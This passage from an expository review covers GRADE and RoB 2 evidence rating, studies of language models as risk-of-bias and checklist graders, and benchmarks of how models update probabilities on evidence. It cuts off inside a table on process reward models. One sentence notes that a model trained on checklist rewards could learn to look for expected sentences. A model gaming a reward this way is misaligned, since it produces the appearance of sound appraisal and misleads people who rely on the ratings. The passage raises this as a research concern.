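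| Publication bias | The trials are large and publicly funded | Moderate or low |

The drop for risk of bias follows a rule from *Effects of rehabilitation and behavior change interventions on physical capacity*, a review of rehabilitation after back surgery. Its reviewers rated evidence down if more than half of the patients came from studies without a low risk of bias. Under *Core GRADE 4*, reviewers also compare the results of the better and worse trials, so a reviewer who found the same effect in both might leave the certainty at high.

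How reviewers rate imprecision depends on what they want to know. If they ask whether drug X lowers mortality at all, the whole confidence interval favours the drug and the certainty stays moderate. If they ask whether it prevents at least 2 deaths per 100, because patients would not accept its side effects for less, the interval includes smaller benefits and the certainty falls to low. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has reviewers choose this target before they judge imprecision. A grader who sees only the final certainty level cannot tell which target the reviewers chose.

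### Rating one trial with RoB 2

RoB 2 is a tool from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, for judging the risk of bias in a single result of a randomised trial. A trial can have a low risk of bias for deaths and a high one for pain, because patients who know they got the drug may report less pain. Reviewers use these ratings when deciding whether to downgrade a body of evidence in GRADE.

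The tool has 22 signalling questions in five domains: randomisation, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Reviewers answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and a flowchart turns the answers for each domain into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

Suppose a trial of drug X lost contact with 15% of its patients. The reviewer works through the questions on missing data:

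1. Are outcomes available for nearly all patients? No.
2. Is there evidence that the missing outcomes did not bias the result? No.
3. Could patients have gone missing for reasons related to whether they died? Probably yes.
4. Is it likely that they did?

Answering "probably no" to the last question leads to a rating of "some concerns", and "probably yes" leads to "high risk". Two careful reviewers can easily disagree on that answer, which can change the rating of the whole trial because the overall rating is generally that of the worst domain. "Some concerns" in several domains can also add up to an overall rating of "high risk".

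### How well trained people agree

Raters appear to agree much more when they follow GRADE's steps. In 2013, Reem Mustafa and colleagues had 15 members of the group that develops GRADE rate the evidence for 16 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single rater was 0.27 when the members went by overall impression and 0.72 when they followed the steps. For ten trained students, it rose from 0.31 to 0.66. These raters were unusually well prepared, so ordinary review teams may agree less.

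Agreement on RoB 2 is lower. In *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), two experts assessed the same 20 trials of treatments for children, and kappa for their answers to the signalling questions was 0.40. Earlier studies found a kappa of about 0.45 for experienced raters' domain ratings. Both experts in *ROBOTO2* saw a model's suggested answers, which probably raised their agreement. One expert was consistently stricter when a paper left something unclear, but the two agreed on everything after meeting to compare their reasons.

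### ROBOTO2

The software, ROBOTO2, finds passages relevant to each signalling question, asks a language model for an answer and applies the flowcharts. In the same project, Chintalapati and colleagues assembled 521 assessments. People made 245 of these without a model and 276 with suggestions from GPT-3.5, and those given suggestions replaced 42% of the model's answers.

They then tested four models against the 245 manual assessments. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet given the full paper, had an overall F1 of 0.71. That figure may be too low, because the model's scores in the five domains ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and a score pooled from the same answers could not be lower than all five. All four models are now at least two generations old.

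Chintalapati and colleagues conclude that models are too severe. On the 276 assisted trials, the model's own answers would have led to 101 high-risk ratings (37%), while the people who checked them gave 47 (17%). But the paper's totals imply that people working without a model rated 109 of their 245 trials (44%) as high risk. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different trials and partly different raters, but the people who checked the model's answers may have been lenient.

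The worst-domain rule can also make a grader look severe even if it has no general tendency towards caution. If a grader wrongly marks down one sound domain in ten, and the errors are independent, 41% of trials that are sound in every domain will lose their low-risk rating.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on whose ratings it is compared with. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports an average accuracy across domains of 65% against published Cochrane ratings and 74% against the study's own expert reviewers. In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the model agreed with people on overall ratings more often than some pairs of human reviewers agree with each other, but less often than the most consistent pairs, who agree about 80% of the time.

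### Do a model's ratings follow from its answers?

RoB 2 makes it possible to check whether a model's answers and ratings are consistent with each other. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark of 626 results from 201 trials. Each model answered the signalling questions, rated the domains and gave an overall rating. The researchers checked whether it had skipped the right conditional questions, whether its domain ratings matched those the flowcharts gave for its own answers, and whether its overall rating matched its worst domain rating.

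Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 98.88% of conditional questions correctly, but only 45.13% of its assessments were fully consistent. The table also compares asking the model directly for a domain rating with applying the flowchart to its answers. Accuracy here means agreement with published expert ratings.

| Model | Domain ratings that match its answers | Fully consistent assessments | Accuracy, asked directly | Accuracy, by flowchart |
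|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 45% | 68% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 38% | 64% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 30% | 61% | 66% |
| GPT 5.1 | 79% | 24% | 55% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 19% | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0% | 37% | 58% |

Most of the fall from 98.88% to 45.13%, which Huang and colleagues call catastrophic, comes from requiring all five domains to be right at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings matched its answers in 95%, 58%, 88%, 97% and 99% of cases in the five domains, and multiplying these gives 47%. Without the 58%, which is for deviations from the intended treatment, the product would be 81%. That domain has seven questions and the most complicated flowchart, so a developer should work on it first.

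Judging by the accuracy columns, a simple remedy is to have the model answer the small questions and a program apply the rules. This helped weaker models most. It cannot correct wrong answers to the small questions, and even a fully consistent model can get all of them wrong.

Two of the benchmark's other findings are less secure. Huang and colleagues report that leading models often gave correct domain ratings that did not follow from their answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they count 805 of 2,769 cases (29%) in which only one of the direct rating and the flowchart's rating was correct. The two ratings must differ in every such case, yet they differed in only 12% of cases overall, so the two figures cannot both be right.

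They also call a correct rating a "blind guess" if the sentences the model quotes overlap too little with those an expert chose. By this measure, the rate of blind guesses was as high as 48%. But a model may have quoted a different sentence that makes the same point. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate fell from 46.5% to 3.1% when the required overlap was lowered from 90% to 10%.

### Reporting is easier to grade than conduct

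STROBE is a 22-item checklist of what a report of an observational study should contain, from the objectives to the handling of missing data. It covers only reporting, so a badly designed study can satisfy every item. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) compared STROBE checklists completed for 17 rheumatology papers by their authors, five human reviewers, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used Gwet's AC1 to measure agreement, because AC1 is less sensitive than kappa to how common each answer is.

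Both models agreed perfectly with every human reviewer (AC1 = 1.000) on items such as the background, objectives and summary of results. These items are a weak test because the papers came from leading journals that require the checklist, and a grader that always answered "yes" would do just as well on sections that every paper contains. But Gemini 3 Pro and the most senior reviewer agreed less often than chance would predict (−0.252) on whether the paper explains how it handled patients lost to follow-up.

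Bilgin and colleagues think the models read too literally. An experienced reviewer can often work out from a flowchart or table what happened to missing patients, even if the text never explains it. But the prompt told the models not to infer missing details, which may explain the literal reading. The comparison also rests on one senior reviewer and 17 papers. On sensitivity analyses, the models agreed more with that reviewer than with the papers' authors, so they may be useful for checking authors' own checklists.

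Judging how researchers ran an observational study is harder. ROBINS-I, a tool for studies without random assignment, covers confounding and selection bias as well as problems that trials can have. Wang, Murad and Rajjo had Claude, Gemini and GPT each apply it twice to 171 studies, and kept only human ratings on which two teams had agreed. For the overall rating, Gemini matched people in 40% of studies and GPT in 23%. Claude gave the same domain rating both times in 80% to 98% of cases but agreed with people in 14% to 69%, so getting the same rating twice from a model is poor evidence that the rating is right.

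### Rewriting the questions

Some disagreements between language models and human raters come from the checklist. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) used such disagreements to revise GRoLTS, a 21-item reporting checklist for studies that group people by how they change over time. These studies typically fit several statistical models and choose one. One item asked whether the paper gave the size of each group "for all models tested". Language models tended to answer "yes" after finding the sizes for one statistical model, while the human raters required them for all. The researchers split the item into two questions, one about the final statistical model and one about all those tested.

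The new checklist replaces vague terms, splits questions that asked two things at once, and drops follow-up questions that required inference. For instance, a question about whether the paper described the distribution of its variables now names the tests that count. Agreement among five language models and one expert rose from a kappa of 0.41 with the old checklist to about 0.60 with the new one.

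Part of this gain came from deleting four troublesome questions, which would raise agreement even if the remaining questions were no clearer. One of the four asked whether the paper plotted the results of every statistical model, which readers may still want to know. For the 38 studies rated with both versions, the researchers also converted the old human answers to fit the new questions instead of collecting new ones.

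Better agreement on items did not always produce a better ranking of studies. On those 38 studies, GPT-5 mini's kappa with the expert rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the correlation between their rankings fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The correlation rose for the other four models. A reviewer who wants to exclude the worst studies should therefore test the model's ranking separately.

### Can software apply GRADE itself?

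There are few recent tests of full GRADE ratings. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a program that uses fixed rules to apply a simplified version of GRADE. On 115 Cochrane reviews, it agreed with human ratings 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Its accuracy was 97% for the number of participants, 98% for the quality of the review's methods, 90% for differences between results and 73% for risk of bias, which depends on judgments like those in RoB 2. If errors in the four components were independent, all four would be right 62% of the time, close to the observed agreement.

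In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models to grade the evidence for medical claims on a four-level scale. Their answers were no better than chance. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations partly recovered the grade (median AUROC 0.72), mostly from cues in the wording.

This is weak evidence about whether models can apply GRADE. The models received each claim without the studies behind it, so they could not check how any trial was run. Also, 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and their grades came from ranking the trials by an automatic risk-of-bias score rather than from a panel's rating of a body of evidence.

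Gordon Guyatt, a physician who helped create GRADE, is working with colleagues on an AI tool for it. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists decisions that a person will still have to specify or check, including the smallest benefit that matters for each outcome, the source for patients' risk without treatment, and how much weight flawed studies may carry before the rating drops. The planned tool will have to justify its key decisions so that a person can check them. In the drug X example, a model could do every calculation correctly and still give the wrong level because nobody had specified whether one death prevented per 100 was enough.

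### What the rules buy, and what critics object to

The main benefit of the rules is that a reader can trace a grade back to small judgments. HIFA (2025), a health information forum, explains that GRADE's summary tables show the size of each effect, the certainty and the reasons for rating up or down. Someone who disagrees with a "moderate" grade for drug X can see that 55% of patients were in trials with missing data, check those trials and change that one decision, which a bare score of 0.7 would not allow.

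Critics object that such ratings reward good reporting. A trial that randomized participants properly but did not describe how can score worse than a weaker trial with a better write-up. RoB 2 partly allows for this by letting reviewers answer "probably yes" instead of "no information" if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and a strict word limit explains the missing detail. But that inference requires knowledge from outside the paper, and reviewers will differ in what they know and how much they trust the unit. Forbidding the inference would make ratings more consistent but less fair to badly written papers. Whether to allow it also matters to developers who use medical checklists as training rewards, since a model could learn to look for the expected sentences.

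Another objection is that four levels discard information. If the cut-off is half of the patients, evidence can stay rated high when 49% of them come from flawed trials, but drops to moderate at 51%. Two small problems can also lower the rating as much as one severe one. Defenders can reply that the summary table keeps the estimate and the reasons, and that a finer scale would mean little when trained raters often disagree on the present one. This reply answers the objection for a reader who has the table, but not for a grader trained only on the final levels, which would have to treat 49% and 51% as different in kind.

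*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to *The BMJ*, complains that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies. A formal label can make a poor judgment look rigorous. GRADE developers Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) concede that its guidance, spread over many papers in 20 years, had become out of date and poorly organised, and they wrote the shorter Core GRADE series to replace it. Clearer guidance may reduce honest mistakes, but it will not stop someone who wants a favourable rating, although others can catch an unjustified rating by checking the reasons listed for it.

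Critics object that GRADE's starting levels undervalue strong observational evidence. Studies of smoking and lung cancer, for example, start at "low" because nobody assigned people to smoke. GRADE's defenders reply that its rules allow a rating to be raised when the effect is large. By the usual convention, a risk ratio above 2 is large, and one above 5 is very large and can raise the rating by two levels. Smokers have a ninefold risk, so well-conducted studies of smoking can reach "high".

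That reply does not cover a good natural experiment with a modest effect, such as the difference-in-differences comparison in which mortality fell by 4 points more at the hospital that adopted drug X. The effect is too small to justify rating the evidence up, so without another reason to do so it stays at low. Caution is reasonable for an ordinary comparison of treated and untreated patients, because a fairly weak hidden trait could produce a modest effect. But this design removes any difference between the hospitals that stays constant over time, and the starting level does not account for this.

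## Do models shift their beliefs by the right amount?

Reviewers assign a GRADE level after gathering all the studies. Someone who reads studies one at a time also has to decide how much each result should change the probability of a claim. A model's "belief" here means only the probability it gives to a claim. Language models usually move this probability in the right direction, but often too far. Training on past experiments corrects much of the error, though mostly for the kinds of experiment the model was trained on.

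### Seven results about one gene

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from published biological data. It has hypotheses from three sources, 96,000 for training and 6,000 for testing.

| Source | Typical hypothesis | What counts as support |
|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M (drug responses) | Drug D raises the activity of gene G in cell line C | A significant rise of more than 41% |
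| DepMap (gene knockouts) | Cell line C needs gene G to grow | A growth score of −0.5 or lower, where −1 is typical of an essential gene, and a probability of at least 0.5 that the need is real |
| GWAS Catalog (genetic associations) | Genetic variant S raises trait T | A p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the stated direction |

For each hypothesis, Igoe and colleagues withheld the experiment that tests it directly and used its result as the correct answer. The model reads up to 16 other results, many of them deliberately irrelevant, and states the probability that the withheld experiment supports the hypothesis. For 768 of the test hypotheses, the model answers again with every number of results from 0 to 16, which shows how much each added result changed the stated probability.

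One hypothesis is that belumosudil, a drug for a complication of transplants, lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of colorectal cancer cells called HCT15. The model sees seven results:

- Belumosudil raised the gene's activity by 78% in lung cancer cells, far more than chance would explain.
- In another line of bowel cancer cells, belumosudil raised it by 11%, which was just statistically significant.
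- Adenosine, a different drug, had no clear effect on the gene in HCT15.
- Artesunate, a malaria drug that the benchmark lists as sharing belumosudil's mechanism, had no clear effect in skin cancer cells.
- Three unrelated combinations of drug and cell line showed no clear effect.

Ibis0, a model that Igoe and colleagues trained for this task, treated the two belumosudil results as evidence against the hypothesis, disregarded the other results and assigned it a probability of 0.20. In the withheld experiment, belumosudil raised the gene's activity by 47%, so the hypothesis failed. The squared error was 0.04, but a single case can't show whether 0.20 was the right probability.

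### Good rankings, poor probabilities

Igoe and colleagues made three versions of Ibis0 by further training an open model, Qwen3-30B. Two versions state a probability as text, one of them after writing out its reasoning, and were trained with a reward of 1 minus the squared error. The third is a classifier that outputs a single number instead of text. The table compares them with other models on the Brier score, where lower is better, and on AUROC, which measures ranking.

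| Model | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were worse than a constant 50%, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. Both models' 95% confidence intervals lie above 0.25, so their scores are significantly worse, though Igoe and colleagues describe them only as not significantly better.

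The models' main fault was stating probabilities that were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. The benchmark may partly explain this, because half of its hypotheses are true, while only about 9% of the original drug-response measurements and 10% of the gene-knockout ones are positive. A model that assumes a 9% rate starts 10 decibans too low, so evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 takes it to 50% instead of 91%. Claude Opus 5's results fit this explanation. It scored 0.338 on drug responses and 0.292 on knockouts, but 0.202 on genetic associations, where the source catalogue is mostly positive findings. However, telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

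Rescaling the probabilities worked better. Igoe and colleagues fitted a simple correction on half of the outcomes from each source and applied it to the other half. Claude Opus 5's score improved to 0.200 and GPT-5.6-Sol's to 0.206, compared with 0.171 for the rescaled classifier. Most of the frontier models' deficit therefore came from the scale of their probabilities. But the correction requires known outcomes from the same kind of experiment, which a laboratory starting new work may not have.

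A good Brier score also doesn't prove that a model weighed the evidence. On genetic associations, the Ibis0 classifier gave the true answer an average probability of 73% before it saw any evidence, and seeing 16 results added only 5 points. Igoe and colleagues attribute this to variants that people tend to inherit together, so learning about one in training nearly reveals the answer for another. The training data also included 53% of the withheld genetic results as evidence, though removing those cases changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 models by at most 0.005. On gene knockouts, by contrast, the classifier started near 50% and the evidence added 18 points.

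Biological knowledge added little on drug responses. A simple program that was given only the numbers, without the names of drugs, genes or cells, scored 0.221, while the classifier scored 0.206 (lower is better). The program achieved two thirds of the classifier's improvement over always answering 50%.

### When an update is too large

To judge single updates, Igoe and colleagues compared the model's odds before and after each result, which gives the result's weight of evidence for the model, w, in decibans. If updates of 10 decibans are the right size, the odds that these hypotheses turn out true should be ten times those of comparable hypotheses whose probability hardly moved. Igoe and colleagues sorted each model's updates into five groups by w. For each group they calculated x, its average update minus that of the group closest to zero, and ψ, how much higher the odds of support turned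 out to be. Both are in decibans. They compared only updates that started from similar probabilities, then fitted a line through the origin with slope

> β = Σxψ / Σx²

A slope of 1 means that the updates are the right size on average. A slope below 1 means that they are too large.

Every model had a slope below 1. The slope was 0.13 for untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, 0.41 for the Ibis0 classifier and 0.89 for Ibis0 without reasoning, the only model whose confidence interval included 1. The frontier models' slopes fell between 0.13 and 0.89. At a slope of 0.13, when a model raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 91%, the outcomes justify raising it to only about 57%.

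A model can overreact to single results and still end with probabilities that are too low. Suppose half of the hypotheses in a set are true, but the model starts at 10%. It is then given a result that should double the odds. If it quadruples them instead, it ends at 31%, when the right answer is 67%. The slope shows the overreaction because it compares hypotheses with the same starting point. The Brier score reflects both the overreaction and the low start.

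The slopes probably overstate how much the text-writing models overreact. Each of their probabilities is a single random draw, and the random part of an update predicts nothing, so it pulls the slope towards zero. The classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so this doesn't affect its 0.41. The calculation also leaves out results that didn't change the stated probability, which were 68% of the total for Ibis0 without reasoning. The 0.89 therefore doesn't measure whether the model was right to ignore them. It may often have been right, since 88% of the drug-response results are inconclusive.

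### Order, conflict and relevance

The order of the results should not affect the final probability. Igoe and colleagues moved one strong result among four positions in a list of ten. Putting it first instead of later raised the classifier's answer by 1.0 deciban and lowered Claude Opus 5's by 0.3, while GPT-5.6-Sol's hardly changed. These effects are small, since an increase of one deciban raises a probability of 50% to only 56%.

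Other researchers have found order effects. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), Lei and Cooper showed that a language model could make different final predictions when given the same observations in a different order, while a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, always made the same ones. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases mostly didn't change a model's estimates, but changing the order of the evidence still did.

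Some models had more trouble with conflicting results. Igoe and colleagues took a supporting result, made a second version with the direction reversed, and showed the model each one alone and then both together. They measured the gap between the update for the pair and the sum of the two separate updates. The gap averaged 7.54 decibans for untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, 4.16 for the Ibis0 classifier, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.26 for GPT-5.6-Sol. A gap isn't always a mistake, because weights of evidence add up only if the results are independent, and a careful reader might reasonably distrust both results when they report opposite outcomes for the same experiment.

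Biologists also ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. For drug responses, they put the same drug in other cells first, followed by drugs with the same mechanism, other drugs in the same cells, a genome-wide summary of the drug's effects, and unrelated experiments. Ibis0 without reasoning matched the rankings most closely, but the rank correlation between relevance and the size of its updates was only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the source. Even an ideal grader's correlation would be well below 1, because a relevant experiment with an inconclusive result should lead to only a small update.

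Claude Opus 5 gave the genome-wide summary more weight than the biologists' ranking would suggest, and all the models gave less weight than expected to drugs with the same mechanism. The models may have been right to give these drugs less weight. EDB-Bio lists artesunate as sharing belumosudil's mechanism because it labels both broadly as "inhibitor/antagonist", but its more detailed entries list different targets.

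### A new field and the next experiment

Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the sources and tested it on the third to see whether the training carried over to new fields.

| Test source | Brier score, trained on the other two | Brier score, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Drug responses | 0.254 | 0.206 |
| Gene knockouts | 0.234 | 0.171 |
| Genetic associations | 0.299 | 0.154 |

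When tested on a field it hadn't trained on, the classifier beat a constant forecast of 50% only for gene knockouts. To see what had carried over, Igoe and colleagues split the Brier score into one part for calibration and another for how well the forecasts separate true hypotheses from false ones. The classifier kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but at most 10% of the improvement in separation.

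Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration may have carried over simply because half of the hypotheses in every source are true. A model that learns to centre its answers on 50% will look better calibrated on all three sources. In a laboratory where only 9% of such hypotheses are true, the same habit would make its estimates too high. A hypothesis that deserves 70% in EDB-Bio would have about a 19% chance of being true in that laboratory on the same evidence. Only someone who knows the local rate can correct for this.

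Published papers would be a harder test than a new source. Each item in EDB-Bio is a structured summary of an experiment's materials, its result, and how it relates to the hypothesis. A reader of papers has to find this information and judge whether confounding, missing data or overstatement has distorted it. The answers in EDB-Bio are also unusually simple, because a threshold turns the result of one experiment into yes or no. A drug that raises a gene's activity by 40% fails, and one that raises it by 42% can pass. All three versions of Ibis0 started from the same model, so it isn't clear how much other models would gain from the training.

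Probabilities can also help a researcher choose the next experiment. An experiment's expected information gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty expected after the result. Uncertainty is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0 bits at certainty. If an experiment is equally likely to raise a hypothesis's probability from 50% to 80% or lower it to 20%, uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits either way, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits.

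Igoe and colleagues had the classifier estimate this gain for 16 candidate experiments whose results were hidden. A second model generated a hypothetical favourable and unfavourable result for each candidate. The first experiment chosen this way gained 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice and at most 0.062 when a language model picked one from the list.

That comparison is biased towards the new method, because the same classifier was used to choose the experiments and to measure the gain. The method picked experiments likely to shift the classifier's probabilities, which tend to shift too far anyway. A fairer measure is the probability given to the true answer. The method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given probability, but it only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5 picking from the list.

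### Testing updates without an answer key

EDB-Bio needs a withheld experiment for every hypothesis. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, instead compared a model's updates with its own other probabilities. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between two quantities:

> expected update = log [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]
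>
> observed update = log [P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Here x is a piece of evidence, c₁ and c₂ are rival claims, and all the probabilities come from the model. By Bayes' theorem, the two quantities should be equal. In one of the paper's examples, someone says "I prefer reading social observers", and the rival claims are that the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. If the model gives that sentence four times as much probability when the favourite is Austen as when it is Shakespeare, then reading the sentence should multiply the model's odds of Austen over Shakespeare by four.

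Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model. The BCC rose from 0.48 for a very small model to 0.74 for the largest, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906. But the updates were too small, with fitted slopes of 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 would be ideal. In the Austen example, a model that starts at even odds should reach 80%. With a slope of 0.46, typical of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it would reach only 65%.

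These small updates are compatible with the overreaction in EDB-Bio, because Imran and colleagues compared updates with the model's own likelihoods, while Igoe and colleagues compared them with outcomes. For example, if a model's likelihoods imply 20 decibans of evidence but outcomes justify only 3, a model that updates by 9 has moved less than its likelihoods imply and more than outcomes justify.

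A model can get a perfect BCC with badly wrong likelihoods, as long as its updates match them, or with updates that are all ten times too large. Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because an error measure would give a perfect score to a model that assigned every word the same probability. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and no chat training, so current systems may behave differently.

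He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use another test that needs no answer key. If a reasoner weighs evidence properly, its current probability should not predict the direction of its next update. They therefore fit

> update = M × starting probability + constant

A positive M means that high starting probabilities tend to rise more than low ones. This pattern, called belief entrenchment, appeared across models in event forecasting, debates about values, and predictions of which papers a conference would accept.

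Good reasoning can produce a positive M if a model's first answers are underconfident, such as 60% for events that happen 80% of the time, because it will move those answers further from 50%. But He, Shirado and colleagues also found that a higher M went with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that underconfident first answers are not the whole explanation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes a related bias. When a model can see its own first answer, its confidence in that answer rises without any new information, and it is less likely to change it when given contrary advice.

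### The same answer on different evidence

As Keynes pointed out, a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose all possible biases of a coin are equally likely at the start. After k heads in n tosses, the probability that the next toss is heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If half the tosses so far were heads, this probability is 0.50. One more head raises it to 0.60 after two tosses, but only to 0.51 after 40.

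Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much evidence a model's belief is worth to the model. They gave it old tosses with a proportion π of heads, added m new tosses with a proportion κ, and fitted

> new prediction = c + aπ + Sκ
>
> w = m × a / S

The weight w is the number of new tosses that count as much as the old belief. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64. Li and colleagues presented the old tosses either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary of the two counts. Both formats contain the same evidence, so w should be 64 for each. They then asked four of the models how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the table gives the resulting weights.

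| Model | Weight of a 64-toss record | Weight of its summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 |

Across nine open models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When Li and colleagues changed the question to the probability of heads on the next toss, the weight of Qwen3.5-397B's summary rose from 9 to 25. A research assistant that replaces its detailed notes with a summary may therefore give the same answer as before but respond differently to the next study.

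Writing out the counts largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned in text before answering, they added the new counts to the old ones and gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a summary or a record. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) similarly found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt, but that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates.

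Scientific evidence rarely comes with a count that a model can write down. In another EDB-Bio case, the cancer drug encorafenib lowered a gene's activity by 28% in lung cancer cells and raised it by 45% in skin cancer cells. A model that has seen these results might reasonably answer 0.5 about a third cell line, and it might give the same answer if it had seen only irrelevant results. Both answers would get the same Brier score, but one more encorafenib result should move the first answer less, because the earlier results already showed that the drug's effect varies between cells.

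## Do graders trained on mathematics work on empirical steps?

Most process reward models (PRMs) were trained to score steps on mathematics problems, and developers would like to reuse them on arguments about evidence. So far they transfer badly. On biology and philosophy exam questions, two mathematics PRMs did hardly better than a simple vote among candidate answers. On clinical reasoning, the best of three tested found less than a third of the errors. Training on other subjects helps. But nearly all of these tests use questions with one official answer, and a grader can do well on them without being able to judge how strongly evidence supports a claim.

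### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from many labeled steps. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources of labels: human annotators, repeated completions of a partly written solution, and a language-model judge.

Human labels are expensive and imperfect. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 80% for the accuracy of the human labels in PRM800K. Experts also disagree about clinical steps. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two physicians independently labelled a sample of 1,000 solutions to medical questions and agreed on 84.7% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.69.

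Steps can be labeled using an answer key instead of an annotator. A model starts from the step in question and finishes the solution several times, and the label is the share of completions that reach the official answer. If six out of eight do, the label is 0.75. This works fairly well in mathematics because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

For the drug X step, the label measures something else. Suppose the question is whether drug X raises mortality, and later trials supplied the official answer. Suppose also that a model finishes each of three hypothetical steps eight times.

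| Step | Answers in eight completions | Label if the drug is harmful | Label if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors chose who got the drug, and more treated patients died, so drug X raises mortality | 8 "yes" | 1 | 0 |
| A large trial assigned the drug by lot, and more treated patients died, so drug X probably raises mortality | 8 "yes" | 1 | 0 |
| Doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients, so these deaths can't show whether it raises mortality | 2 "yes", 1 "no", 5 "can't tell" | 0.25 | 0.125 |

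The bad inference and the sound one get identical labels, whichever way the later trials turned out. The careful third step scores low in both cases, because "can't tell" never matches the answer key. In a real example from MedPRMBench, a solution includes a made-up blood-test result, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the correct diagnosis. Completion labels would probably mark the made-up result as correct.

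Completions could still be useful if there were many cases with the same evidence but different answers. In the 300 simulated hospitals with a gap like Study A's, the drug was harmful in 200, so the labels for "drug X raises mortality" would average 0.67, the right grade. A PRM trained on all 300 could learn that average. Exam questions don't come in such sets, so a PRM may instead learn which answers are true.

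A language-model judge reads the step itself and costs much less than an expert. For VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B look for the first bad step in each of 84,098 solutions to exam questions. The prompt defined good, acceptable and bad steps and included the correct answer. The researchers checked 90 solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution had no bad step and 70% of the verdicts that it had one, which suggests an overall accuracy of about 75%.

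When the researchers removed the definitions and the answer from the judge's prompt, agreement on the solutions the judge had first passed fell from 83% to 7%. Without them, the judge must have marked errors in nearly all the sound solutions in that group. Because the researchers removed both at once, it isn't clear which mattered more. If it was the answer, the method won't work for open research questions, which have no answer key.

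### Mathematics graders in other fields

Zeng and colleagues tested mathematics PRMs on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. A small language model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution's lowest step score became its weight in a vote. Two solutions that choose answer B and score 0.9 each would outweigh three that choose A and score 0.2 each. The table shows, for two of the PRMs, how many percentage points the weights added to a plain majority vote. One, Math-Shepherd, learned from completion labels.

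| Field | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
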